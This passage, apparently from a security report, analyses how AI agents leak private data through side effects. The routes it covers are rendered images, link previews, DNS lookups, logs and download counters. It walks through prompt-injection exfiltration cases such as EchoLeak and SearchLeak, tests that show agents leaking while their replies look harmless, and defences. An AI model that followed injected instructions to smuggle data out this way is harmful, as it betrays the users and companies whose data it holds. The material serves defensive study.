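| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Any read or write in an untrusted app | Enable only trusted apps |
| High | A write in a trusted app, with broad or uncertain visibility | Avoid it without confirmation that the side effect is hidden from a malicious actor |
| Medium | A write in a trusted app, with limited visibility | Enable it only when confident that just trusted people can see the side effect |
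| Medium | A read in a trusted app | Less likely than a write to carry data out, but can supply sensitive data to steal |
| Medium | A search of an index that administrators manage | Avoids some live requests to the provider, but can still expose sensitive information |

The tiers rank the same write differently depending on who can see it, which a fixed "write" label cannot do. Treating uncertain visibility as high risk is also sensible, because an administrator who doesn't know who can read a folder has no grounds for assuming it is safe. However, OpenAI's criterion is looser than the test of authorised readers. If an agent saves the payroll where all the staff can read it, the data have leaked, but an administrator who trusts the staff could still put the write in the medium tier.

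The harder problem is that administrators enable an action, such as creating a file, while each folder has its own sharing settings. To place the action in the medium tier, an administrator must be confident that outsiders can't read any folder in which a member's agent might create a file. Checking every folder once isn't enough, because folders can be opened later. Suppose 200 folders are closed to outsiders when checked, and each then has a 1% chance per month of being opened to one. After a year, about 23 would have been opened. Where "Anyone" links exist, an administrator can't list the readers even with a fresh check.

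Administrators can limit what people share. According to Vanderbilt University's OneDrive help, an organisation may disable "Anyone" links. Microsoft lets owners stop editors from resharing a file, and GitHub lets an organisation restrict visibility changes to its owners. If a workspace has these controls and no outside members, an administrator can reasonably believe that only staff will see what an agent writes there.

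Such settings apply only to accounts the company controls, and most of the repositories in Glow's investigation belonged to employees personally. The administrator would also have to make sure the agent can't write to any other account. Few general-purpose office assistants are restricted this tightly, so for most of them creating a file belongs in the high tier.

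## Replies that trigger network requests when displayed

A company that has closed every folder to outsiders can still lose data when its AI assistant answers a question, because the program that displays the answer may contact other computers. The answer involves no tool call, so there is no tool to label and no call for the client to block or show to the user.

When displaying a reply triggers a network request, the cause is usually an image. Chat assistants format their replies in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, bold text, links and images. The reply contains the image's web address, and many clients fetch the image as soon as they display the reply. The image's server receives the whole address, including any text after the site's name. If a prompt injection has caused the assistant to put private data in that text, the user's browser sends the data to the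 attacker when it loads the image. As Microsoft (2025) explains, the user doesn't have to click anything. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but it sends nothing until a person or program opens it.

If the client loads the image, the observers of a reply, O(a,e), therefore include whoever runs the image's server. A developer who looks for external communication in the agent's list of tools will miss this channel. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, treats any chat interface as vulnerable if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images.

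### The same reply in different clients

Suppose the assistant's answer contains one image address and one link, both with private data in them.

| Client | What it does with the reply | Which outsider receives data without a click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain terminal | Prints both addresses as text | None |
| Browser chat that displays Markdown images | Requests the image immediately | The operator of the image's server |
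| Messaging app with link previews | Fetches the linked page to show its title and picture | The operator of the linked site |
| Client that blocks outside images | Leaves the image out or waits for a click | None |

The terminal is safe only while it just prints characters. Some terminals and code editors can also display images, and the user can always open the link manually.

Slack and Discord fetch links posted in a conversation to build previews. Willison (2024) warns in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot with access to private data can leak it through these fetches, and adds that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that OpenClaw, an agent people talk to through messaging apps, was exposed to this leak under Telegram's default configuration.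 Turning off previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak. An employee who switches from a terminal to Telegram to talk to the assistant therefore adds an observer, even though the agent's tools stay the same.

GitHub stopped Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, from displaying images from untrusted domains. Anthropic made Claude wait for the user to click "Show Image" before displaying an image, according to *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger considered that fix imperfect, though it ended the automatic leak. One problem is that users can't tell from the words "Show Image" that a click may send data out. Most testers in Anthropic's later study approved a plainly dangerous command, so many users would probably click a button that looks harmless.

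More than one client can also display the same reply. PromptArmor told OpenAI that the log pages of OpenAI's developer platform displayed images in stored replies. A company could suppress images in its own application, but the data would still leave when one of its developers opened the log to review a flagged reply.

### The first reports and fixes

Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In Microsoft's Bing Chat, a comment or advertisement on a web page could make the assistant send out other text from that page, along with a summary of the conversation. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* gives April 8 as the date of the report to Microsoft and June 15 as the date of Microsoft's notice of a fix.

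The fix included a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page allows the browser to load images and other resources. In Rehberger's tests, the new policy let Bing Chat load images from only four domains, all belonging to Bing. The browser enforces the policy however persuasive the injected text is. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence because it guarantees that a particular attack fails, whereas a probabilistic defence, such as a classifier that looks for malicious text, only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect prompt injection, so Microsoft also tries to block what the injected instructions would achieve.

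Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on Claude within two weeks in July 2023. OpenAI did not release its first fix until December. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) explains that the client now checked with OpenAI's servers whether each image was safe before displaying it, rather than blocking all outside images. *OpenAI Rolls Out Imperfect Fix for ChatGPT Data Leak Flaw* (Rigby) reports that the iOS app did not yet make that check, so a reply that was harmless in a browser could leak data on a phone. By June 2024, Willison had also recorded the flaw in Google Bard, Google NotebookLM, Amazon Q and Writer.com.

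### EchoLeak and the Copilot flaws of 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider obtain this material by sending the employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only to later ask Copilot a question that caused it to read the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from an AI product in use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's demonstration on Bing Chat two years earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and some kinds of links from content arriving from outside.

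Copilot already had a content security policy when Aim Labs found EchoLeak, but one of the Microsoft services on the approved list would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted only an approved domain, as the policy required, and the service then passed the data to an outsider.

The public vulnerability record for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (GCVE, 2025). The assessors agreed on how easy the attack was and how badly it damaged confidentiality, but disagreed on whether its effects spread beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft judged that they did. This is part of the reason its score is higher.

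In January 2026, Microsoft patched another Copilot leak, Reprompt, which let attackers steal data from users of the consumer version. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* reports that the flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack used web requests that Copilot itself made, not displayed images, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*. In March, Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw that could leak data through Copilot without a click, according to TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent*.

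Another flaw fixed in March, CVE-2026-24299, exposed emails and anything else that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read on the user's behalf. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists it as not exploited. While investigating it, Rehberger noticed that Copilot's content security policy depended on the page hosting it. Excel Online and SharePoint Online, for example, gave the browser different lists of approved domains, so the same reply could be blocked on one page and send data out from another. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* concludes that a vendor whose assistant runs inside other companies' pages must make clear who is responsible for the policy. A host page can also require a minimum policy, and Kokatsu's *Piloting Edge Copilot* describes how Microsoft Edge did this for the Copilot page embedded in it.

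In June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory on SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw exposed emails and authentication codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click once, on a link. Copilot could then treat text in the link as an instruction to search for data and send it out, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical but states that Microsoft had already fixed it and that nobody had exploited it.

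Copilot had software that removed dangerous content from replies. But UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* reports that the browser briefly displayed each reply, and sent the requests in it, before that software had finished. The content security policy also failed to stop the requests, because they went to an approved Microsoft domain that forwarded them. EchoLeak had exposed the same weakness a year earlier. A list of approved domains controls where the browser sends a request, but the receiving service may send the data elsewhere.

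### OpenAI's public-address check

OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites for a similar reason. Many legitimate sites use redirects, which send a visitor on to another address. If software checks only the first domain, it will approve a link that starts at a well-known site and ends at an attacker's. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also argues that people use far more of the web than a short list can cover, and that a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

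ChatGPT instead checks whether the complete address was already public:

1. A crawler, which is a program that finds web pages much as a search engine does, records public addresses in an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, to open a page or show an image, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the index. A match on the domain alone is not enough.
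3. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The crawler recorded each address independently of the conversation, so an address the assistant makes up to hold a payroll figure will almost certainly not be in the index. Allowing only indexed addresses also removes most of the danger from redirects, because a site can pass on only what it receives, and an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

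The check, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covers pages opened in its Atlas browser and searches made by Deep Research, its research agent. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT rarely needs to intervene, and when it asks the user to confirm, it shows the information that would be sent. That makes the question much easier to answer than a prompt about saving a file, which doesn't show who can open the folder.

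OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It doesn't promise that the page is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions. The drawback is that the agent can't open legitimate pages the crawler hasn't seen, such as a report published that morning, without a warning.

An agent can also reveal information through its choice of which public pages to open. For instance, if something in a payroll file leads it to fetch a public weather page, the check allows the request. An attacker could try to cause such visits deliberately. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, discusses this risk. In Embrace The Red's commentary on the paper, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger judges the check a significant improvement but thinks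 small amounts of data can still get out. He suggests storing recently fetched pages for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session, either of which would reduce the leakage but not end it.

The check also protects only the features that use it. OpenAI's 2023 version was missing from both the iOS and macOS apps, and Rehberger warns that a developer who doesn't know about the current check could build a new feature without it. Google has published a comparable defence for its Gemini assistant. Rehberger doubted in 2026 that Microsoft's Copilots had one.

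Other developers have had to tighten their rules about which addresses an agent may open. Willison (2026) describes a test in which Claude's tool for fetching web pages leaked a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had already fetched.

### Measuring traffic instead of replies

A tester who reads only an agent's replies can miss most of the data it leaks. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by recording an agent's network traffic alongside its replies. The agent leaked data by calling a web-request tool, not through the display of its replies. Link previews did, however, deliver the attacker's instructions to the model. When a user mentioned a link, software automatically fetched the page's title, description and text for the model to read, and the instructions came with them.

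The researchers, who work at eBay, ran a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on their own machines. They placed sensitive data in the text the model could see and had a simulated user ask it to summarise a page. The page contained instructions for the agent to send the data to a server that the researchers controlled. They varied the position of the instructions on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and which of two versions of the attack the page used. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the server received nothing.

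In 423 of the 480 attack runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the server. In 95% of those runs, its reply looked harmless. Someone who checked only the replies would have noticed about 21 of the 423 and estimated the attack's success rate at roughly 4%.

The 88.1% figure counts any request to the server, whether or not it contained sensitive data. The distinction makes little difference for the simpler version of the attack, where 238 of 240 runs produced a request, and in 232 the first request contained sensitive data.

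These rates are a poor guide to current commercial agents. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy, with the data in plain view and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that only explained how to call tools. They argue that more capable models could be even more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably, but they didn't test any. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT, where safety training defeats most known attempts, suggests otherwise. The difference between replies and traffic is more likely to hold for commercial agents, since a capable model that fell for the attack could just as easily write a normal summary afterwards.

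The researchers then compared defences, using the simpler attack with the instructions in the body of the page and 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following instructions from web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark outside content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
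| The system prompt and the tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

Warning the model helped somewhat, but more than half the attacks still succeeded with both warnings in place. Adding the tags to the system prompt lowered the number of successes from 20 to 17, a difference too small to mean much in 30 runs. The agent tried to send a request in every run, but the allowlist blocked them all because software enforced it after the model had made its decision.

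However, the researchers tested both the allowlist and the software that blocked suspicious addresses on easy cases. They chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the allowlist, whereas EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data through approved domains. The blocking software rejected, among other things, any address whose path contained the word "collect", and the addresses in the paper's examples contain that word.

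The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter that inspects outgoing requests shouldn't affect how often the agent tries to make them, yet the attempt rate fell to 23.3% with the first filter and to zero with the second. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the second filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. The agent never tried to send anything in the 30 runs with that filter, so those runs don't show whether the filter would have caught an attempt.

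Recording traffic can also miss leaks. The researchers' server recorded only web requests, and they did not examine whether data could leave when a computer looks up a site's name before requesting a page.

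## Name lookups and logs as by-products of ordinary actions

Before a program contacts a website, it usually has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The lookup sends the site's name to other computers, even if the program never connects to the site. If an agent has put private data in the name, the lookup sends that data out too.

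### How a lookup travels

Say a program on the office assistant's computer needs the address of files.example.com.

1. The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for many computers. The company, its internet provider or its cloud provider usually runs the resolver.
2. If the resolver has recently answered the same question, it replies from memory and the lookup goes no further.
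3. Otherwise the resolver asks other servers, ending with the authoritative name server for example.com. The domain's owner chooses this server, and it answers for the names under the domain.
4. The authoritative server returns the address, and the resolver passes it back to the program.

The operators of the resolver and the authoritative server see the full name, and so does anyone who can read their logs. Anyone can register a domain and run its name server, so an attacker can observe every lookup under that domain that a resolver forwards. The attacker then belongs to O(a,e) for any action that causes such a lookup, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed.

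### Sandboxes that pass lookups outward

A sandbox can block every connection to the internet and still let DNS lookups through. The program contacts only a resolver inside the provider's network, and the resolver contacts servers outside it. *Protect against advanced DNS threats with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that lookups sent to Amazon's resolver bypass AWS's other network controls, including its main network firewall. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) shows how to restrict agents to approved domains by checking the name a program gives when it opens a web connection. The lookup has normally happened by then, and AWS treats DNS filtering as a separate layer.

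ChatGPT had this gap in the environment where it runs code and analyses files. The environment blocked ordinary outbound requests but still resolved domain names, as Salmon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries*. Security researchers demonstrated the flaw with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and received a normal-looking assessment, while DNS lookups carried the patient's identity and the assessment to the researchers' server. ChatGPT is supposed to ask the user before it sends data to a third party, but it didn't ask because it didn't treat a lookup as an external transfer. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

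AWS initially defended similar behaviour in its Code Interpreter, a service in which agents run code, where a network setting called Sandbox mode passed lookups outward. An AWS spokesperson told CSO, a security news site, that code in the sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon's storage service, S3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS considered this intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. The explanation is reasonable for S3 lookups, but a program that needs to find one storage service doesn't need a resolver that forwards lookups for every name. According to Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS had tightened Sandbox mode by April 2026. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as giving "limited external network access to AWS services".

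Before that change, one security expert had advised customers to switch to VPC mode, which connects the tool to the customer's own private cloud network. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* states that a tool connected this way has no internet access by default. But when Gębala tested VPC mode on 26 April, lookups still got out unless the customer had added a DNS filter. An automated AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode but passes one in VPC mode whether or not its network has a DNS filter. A pass, like a permission label, therefore doesn't settle whether data can leave.

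A DNS filter can block domains known to be malicious and allow the rest, or allow only domains that the customer trusts, according to AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic*. Blocking known malicious domains does little against an attacker who registers a new one. AWS also sells a more advanced version that looks for unusual names and patterns of lookups.

### Lookups that coding agents ran without asking

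Coding agents have leaked data through lookups because of mistaken permission labels. Claude Code used to have a list of commands it considered safe to run without asking. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the list as too broad, since an injected instruction could make the agent read a file and send its contents out without confirmation. Rehberger had found that the list included several network-diagnostic commands. Looking up a name changes nothing on the user's computer, so someone classifying these commands could easily have called them read-only. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic had fixed it by 6 June.

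Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, had a similar flaw. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes what could leak as "metadata", although the title of Rehberger's original post refers to secrets. The attack required the developer to accept a suggestion that an attacker had influenced. Since 29 July 2025, the assistant has asked for confirmation before running the commands involved.

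A prompt is better than nothing, but a user who approves most prompts is unlikely to recognise that a routine network test can send a file to a stranger.

### How much can leave through lookups

An office network can't turn lookups off, because nearly everything its users do online depends on them. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) instead tried to limit how much data could leave unnoticed. They tested their method on 230 billion lookups from networks in the US and China, collected from three research centres, a university campus, a server used by several Chinese universities, and an exchange that pools traffic from many organisations.

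Looking for strange names would not have worked, because ordinary traffic is full of them. On one day at a US national laboratory, computers made 76,523 lookups of names with more than 100 characters, some of them long strings of apparent gibberish from backup and antivirus services. Counting the volume of lookups was no better. A simple detector that added up the length of all the names sent to each domain produced 200 times as many alerts as the researchers' own method, which has four steps:

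1. Software groups each day's lookups by the computer that made them (the client) and by registered domain, such as example.com.
2. For each group, it lists what the domain's name server could observe: the names, the types of record requested, and the time between lookups in units of 10 milliseconds.
3. It compresses each list with standard compression programs and keeps the smallest result. The compression is lossless, so the original list can always be rebuilt exactly.
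4. It adds the sizes together. If the total reaches 4,096 bytes, an analyst investigates the domain, unless somebody has already inspected and cleared it.

The compressed size of the list of lookups limits how much the lookups could have communicated, whatever code the sender used. Suppose the compressed list can be at most *n* bits long. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) different files that short, and each possible list compresses to a different file, so the sender has fewer than 2^(*n*+1) lists to choose from. Choosing one of them conveys less than *n* + 1 bits.

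Paxson and colleagues checked the estimates by sending files of known size through lookups. The estimates were 5% to 11% too high, which is the safe direction for a limit. On the three networks where they could distinguish individual clients and used the 4,096-byte threshold, the method flagged at most about two new domains in a typical week. Across all the data, they confirmed 59 hidden channels. At least 54 of these were ways around censorship or Wi-Fi charges, so the study shows that the method finds hidden channels but provides little evidence of how often thieves use them.

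The threshold is 4,096 bytes per day for each combination of client and registered domain. It works well against bulk theft. At that rate, copying a one-gigabyte database from one computer to one domain would take about 670 years. But a payroll file of 20,000 bytes would take only five days, and more than 100 encryption keys of 32 bytes each could leave in a single day without an alert.

Lowering the threshold quickly adds to analysts' work. At the industrial laboratory in the study, going from 4,096 to 256 bytes would have raised the number of domains to investigate from about two a week to about 100, and a 32-byte key would still have fitted under the limit. Extrapolating the measured trend down to 32 bytes gives about 1,600 domains a week, which gives an idea of how hard it would be to catch a single key this way.

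The threshold also doesn't limit the total amount of data that leaves the company. As Paxson and colleagues acknowledge, data spread across several domains or clients can exceed 4,096 bytes without any one combination of domain and client reaching that threshold. And a domain that an analyst has cleared no longer triggers alerts.

Name lookups are easier to control in an agent's sandbox than on an office network, because the sandbox may need only a few destinations. Its operator can restrict lookups to those names, or give the sandbox no resolver and have a program outside it look up approved destinations. Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH, for example, does not support direct DNS queries.

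### Secrets in logs

Blocking a lookup stops the name from reaching an outsider, but the name may still end up in a log. AWS's sample log entry for a blocked lookup includes the full name and identifies the machine that requested it. When the firewall for GitHub's coding agent blocks a request, GitHub displays a warning with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a password in the address would also appear in the warning.

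Storing secrets in logs is an old software problem. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses covers it in *CWE-532*, the standard entry for products that write sensitive information to a log file. MITRE warns that logs often give attackers "an additional, less-protected path to acquiring the information". It advises developers not to write secrets to logs, to protect log files from unauthorised access, and to remove debugging logs before release. When excerpted, GCVE's *CWE-532* listed 2,005 published vulnerabilities that refer to MITRE's entry.

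The entry is stricter than the test of authorised readers used here, by which a log leaks data d only if one of its readers is outside R(d). The entry counts a secret in a log as a weakness even if everyone who can open the log already knows the secret. This stricter rule makes sense for passwords, which a program rarely needs to log. It is harder to apply to an agent, whose log may be useful because it records what the agent read and did.

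MITRE also rates automated source code analysis, which traces the paths by which sensitive data can reach a log, as highly effective at finding this weakness. With an agent, a single path may carry everything the model reads, sensitive or not, so the analysis can show that secrets might reach the log but not which entries contain them.

### Who reads the records

An action by the office assistant can leave data in several kinds of record, some of which the company doesn't control.

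| Record | What it may contain | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | Prompts, tool calls and their results | Developers, administrators and any outside monitoring company | Depends on the operator's settings |
| Error report | Data the program was handling when it failed | Developers and any outside error-reporting service | Depends on the developer or the service |
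| Build log | Output from automated jobs that test or package code | People with access to the repository, or the public if it is public | 90 days by default on GitHub |
| Usage statistics | Counts that change when someone makes a request | Often the public | As long as the site publishes them |
| Web server log | The addresses that visitors requested | The site's operator, its hosting company and any analytics service | The site's operator decides |

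Agent traces are the most detailed of these records, since they can reproduce a whole session. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, advised developers in 2025 to leave prompts and model outputs out of traces unless the operator opts in. For operators who want the text, it suggested storing it separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. Claude Code sends monitoring data through OpenTelemetry only if the operator turns this on. *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, counts that default as a risk because it leaves the operator without a structured record of tool calls and permission decisions.

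AWS's browser tool for agents can record sessions and save them to a storage location the customer chooses, and anyone who can read that location can see what appeared in the agent's browser. In ChatGPT's managed workspaces, eligible administrators can review records of app activity. Assigning an employee to a Lockdown Mode role to protect confidential files reduces what can leave through the web, but OpenAI notes that Lockdown Mode does not by itself change which records are available.

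Error reports and build logs tend to capture secrets by accident. In one of MITRE's examples, an app that crashes writes the user's details, including their location, to a log. In another, a failed database query produces an error message that exposes table and column names. MITRE also lists a real case in which the password for a private key ended up in a build log. A build log that only employees can read may become public later if its repository does.

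Usage statistics can leak private data even though they contain only numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw that made this possible through download counts. Anthropic had approved the whole domain of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so Claude Code could fetch any page there without asking. Hugging Face counted some of these fetches as downloads. An attacker who injected instructions into the agent's session could make the agent change the counts on the attacker's own files in a way that conveyed private data. The advisory classes the flaw as a covert storage channel and rates its severity as medium. Anthropic has fixed it.

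The fetches in that attack only read files, and they went to an approved domain. The attacker didn't need to operate a server or see Hugging Face's logs. To foresee that the attacker could observe the fetches, a developer would have had to know that the site counted downloads and who could see the counts.

The company cannot control a web server's logs once a request arrives. OpenAI points out that websites commonly keep requested addresses in server logs and analytics. If an agent mistakenly puts something confidential in an address, even an honest site can expose it to its staff or an analytics provider. The company can ask the site to delete the entry but cannot check that every copy is gone.

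### Auditing against confidentiality

If a company responded by logging less, it would miss leaks. Most of the leaks in Lan and colleagues' experiment showed up only in the record of network traffic, and Paxson and colleagues' method needs a record of lookups. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a well-known list of security risks for web applications, puts insufficient logging and the logging of secrets in the same category, though fixing one can make the other worse.

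Redaction, which means removing sensitive text before storing a log entry, is the least disruptive remedy. It works best on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and many kinds of access key. In 2023, Apple fixed a privacy flaw in its operating systems by improving the redaction of log entries, according to GCVE. An agent's text is harder to redact because the model may summarise a salary or a diagnosis in its own words, leaving no pattern for a filter to match. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If software removes the private part of a web address, an investigator can see that the agent contacted a strange site but not what it sent.

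Restricting access to a log keeps the evidence and reduces the number of people who can see it. But one log often contains data with different authorised readers. If a log contains data d₁ to dₙ, only people in all of the sets R(d₁) to R(dₙ) may read the whole log. Suppose the assistant handles a payroll file, which the finance and personnel departments may read, and a legal file, which the finance and legal departments may read. Only the finance department may read the complete log, so the security analyst looking for leaks may not. Storing the text of each session separately from the record of tool calls, as OpenTelemetry suggests, lets the analyst see which tools the agent called and request the text only when something looks wrong. This separation doesn't help with records that belong to somebody else, such as a website's log.

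Short retention limits the damage if someone later gains access to a log, and some kinds of detection need very little history. The real-time version of Paxson and colleagues' method produces a summary for each client and domain after 24 hours, then discards the detailed data. An investigation may need much more history. The Hugging Face flaw affected every version of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until the fix in June 2026. Anthropic had already reached version 1.0.4 by June 2025, so the flaw was at least about a year old when the company fixed it. A customer who kept records of the agent's web requests for 30 days could not have checked whether anyone had exploited the flaw during most of that time.

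A sensible compromise is to redact what software can recognise in session text, delete the text quickly, and keep a smaller record of tool calls and destinations for a year or more under restricted access. The name in a lookup or the address in a web request may contain the stolen data, so this record needs the same protection as the files the agent was reading, though companies often treat such records as harmless metadata.

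## Covert channels and their capacity

Hugging Face's download counter was built to show which files were popular, but an attacker could have used it to receive private data from Claude Code. Computer scientists have studied this kind of misuse since Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and referred to the program as a service. When an attacker's instructions reach the office assistant, the company is the customer, the assistant is the service, and the attacker is the owner.

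Customers can complain when a service does its job badly, because the output contains evidence of it. But a service can leak data and still return a perfect result, and Lampson notes that the customer will generally have no sign that anything has escaped.

### Lampson's three classes

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- **Storage channels** use places that the operating system maintains, where the service can write and another program can read, either at once or later. The simplest is a file in the owner's directory.
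- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner has to get a copy of the bill, so the service can make the amount depend on the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
- **Covert channels** are "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example is the service's effect on the system's load. A program that works hard slows down others on the same computer, and one of those can measure the delay.

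Other users' programs also affect the load, which makes the signal noisy. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get a message through reliably if the service has any effect on the system, however small, though noise makes the message slower to send.

### Four rules, and what they would cost an agent

Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it can't keep one customer's data and reveal it during a later call. An assistant that remembers things between sessions fails this condition. Lampson then gave four rules.

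| Rule | What it requires | What it would mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Total isolation | The confined program calls no other program | It has no tools |
| Transitivity | Any untrusted program that it calls is confined too | The company either trusts or confines every tool server |
| Masking | The caller determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels | The company settles the content and timing of each message in advance |
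| Enforcement | The operating system makes the program's covert effects match what the caller specified | Software outside the model holds its activity to a fixed pattern |

Total isolation would be enough by itself to confine the program, but Lampson considered it impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. Transitivity allows the program to call others, but the customer must then depend on the trusted ones, above all the operating system.

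Masking a bill means letting the customer decide what to pay. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, where the customer works out the price from the vendor's published terms and the service can refuse the job. The refusal may itself reveal something, because an owner who learns that the service refused one job and accepted another has learned one bit. For an agent, masking would also remove most of the benefit, since a company that already knew exactly what an email should contain wouldn't need an assistant to write it.

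A trusted operating system has to block every channel, so someone has to list them all. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as a complete list only for the sake of argument. He also warned that enforcement may be expensive. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the cheaper alternative of limiting how fast covert channels can carry data.

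### Covert channels, hidden content and side channels

The terms have changed since 1973. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers now count storage channels as covert, along with timing channels such as the one based on system load. They call the misuse of a legitimate channel "information hiding". GitLab's description of the Hugging Face flaw as a covert storage channel would have been contradictory under Lampson's definitions.

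The modern distinction between covert channels and information hiding depends on what the two parties are allowed to do. In a covert channel, parties who are forbidden to communicate do so by affecting something they share. In information hiding, they are allowed to discuss certain subjects, and the sender hides forbidden data in a permitted message. For example, if the office assistant is allowed to email a customer about an invoice, it could conceal a payroll figure in that email.

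A side channel has an eavesdropper but no cooperating sender. For instance, a rival might guess from a burst of late-night activity that a company is preparing a deal. An attacker who controls the sender can choose the most valuable data and resend them until they arrive, whereas an eavesdropper gets only what the system happens to reveal. The test of authorised readers covers both cases because it depends only on what an observer can learn.

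Covert channels become important only after a company has closed the easier routes. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, calls them irrelevant wherever users control access to their own files, because a malicious program acting for such a user can share the file directly. Likewise, an attacker has little reason to use a download counter if the assistant can save the payroll to a public folder.

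### Storage or timing?

Under the usual definitions, a sender uses a storage channel by changing something the receiver can read, and a timing channel by changing how long something takes. Gligor keeps the two terms for consistency with US government standards but states that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between the channels. Both need a shared resource that the sender can alter, and the parties can often use a stored marker instead of a clock, or a clock instead of a stored marker.

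Wray (1992) discusses channels that have features of both storage and timing channels. Researchers disagreed about how to classify one such channel, which uses the arm that moves across a disk to read it. The arm stays where the last request left it, so its position stores information, but another program can discover that position only from how the disk handles later requests. Millen jokingly described it as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or possibly the reverse.

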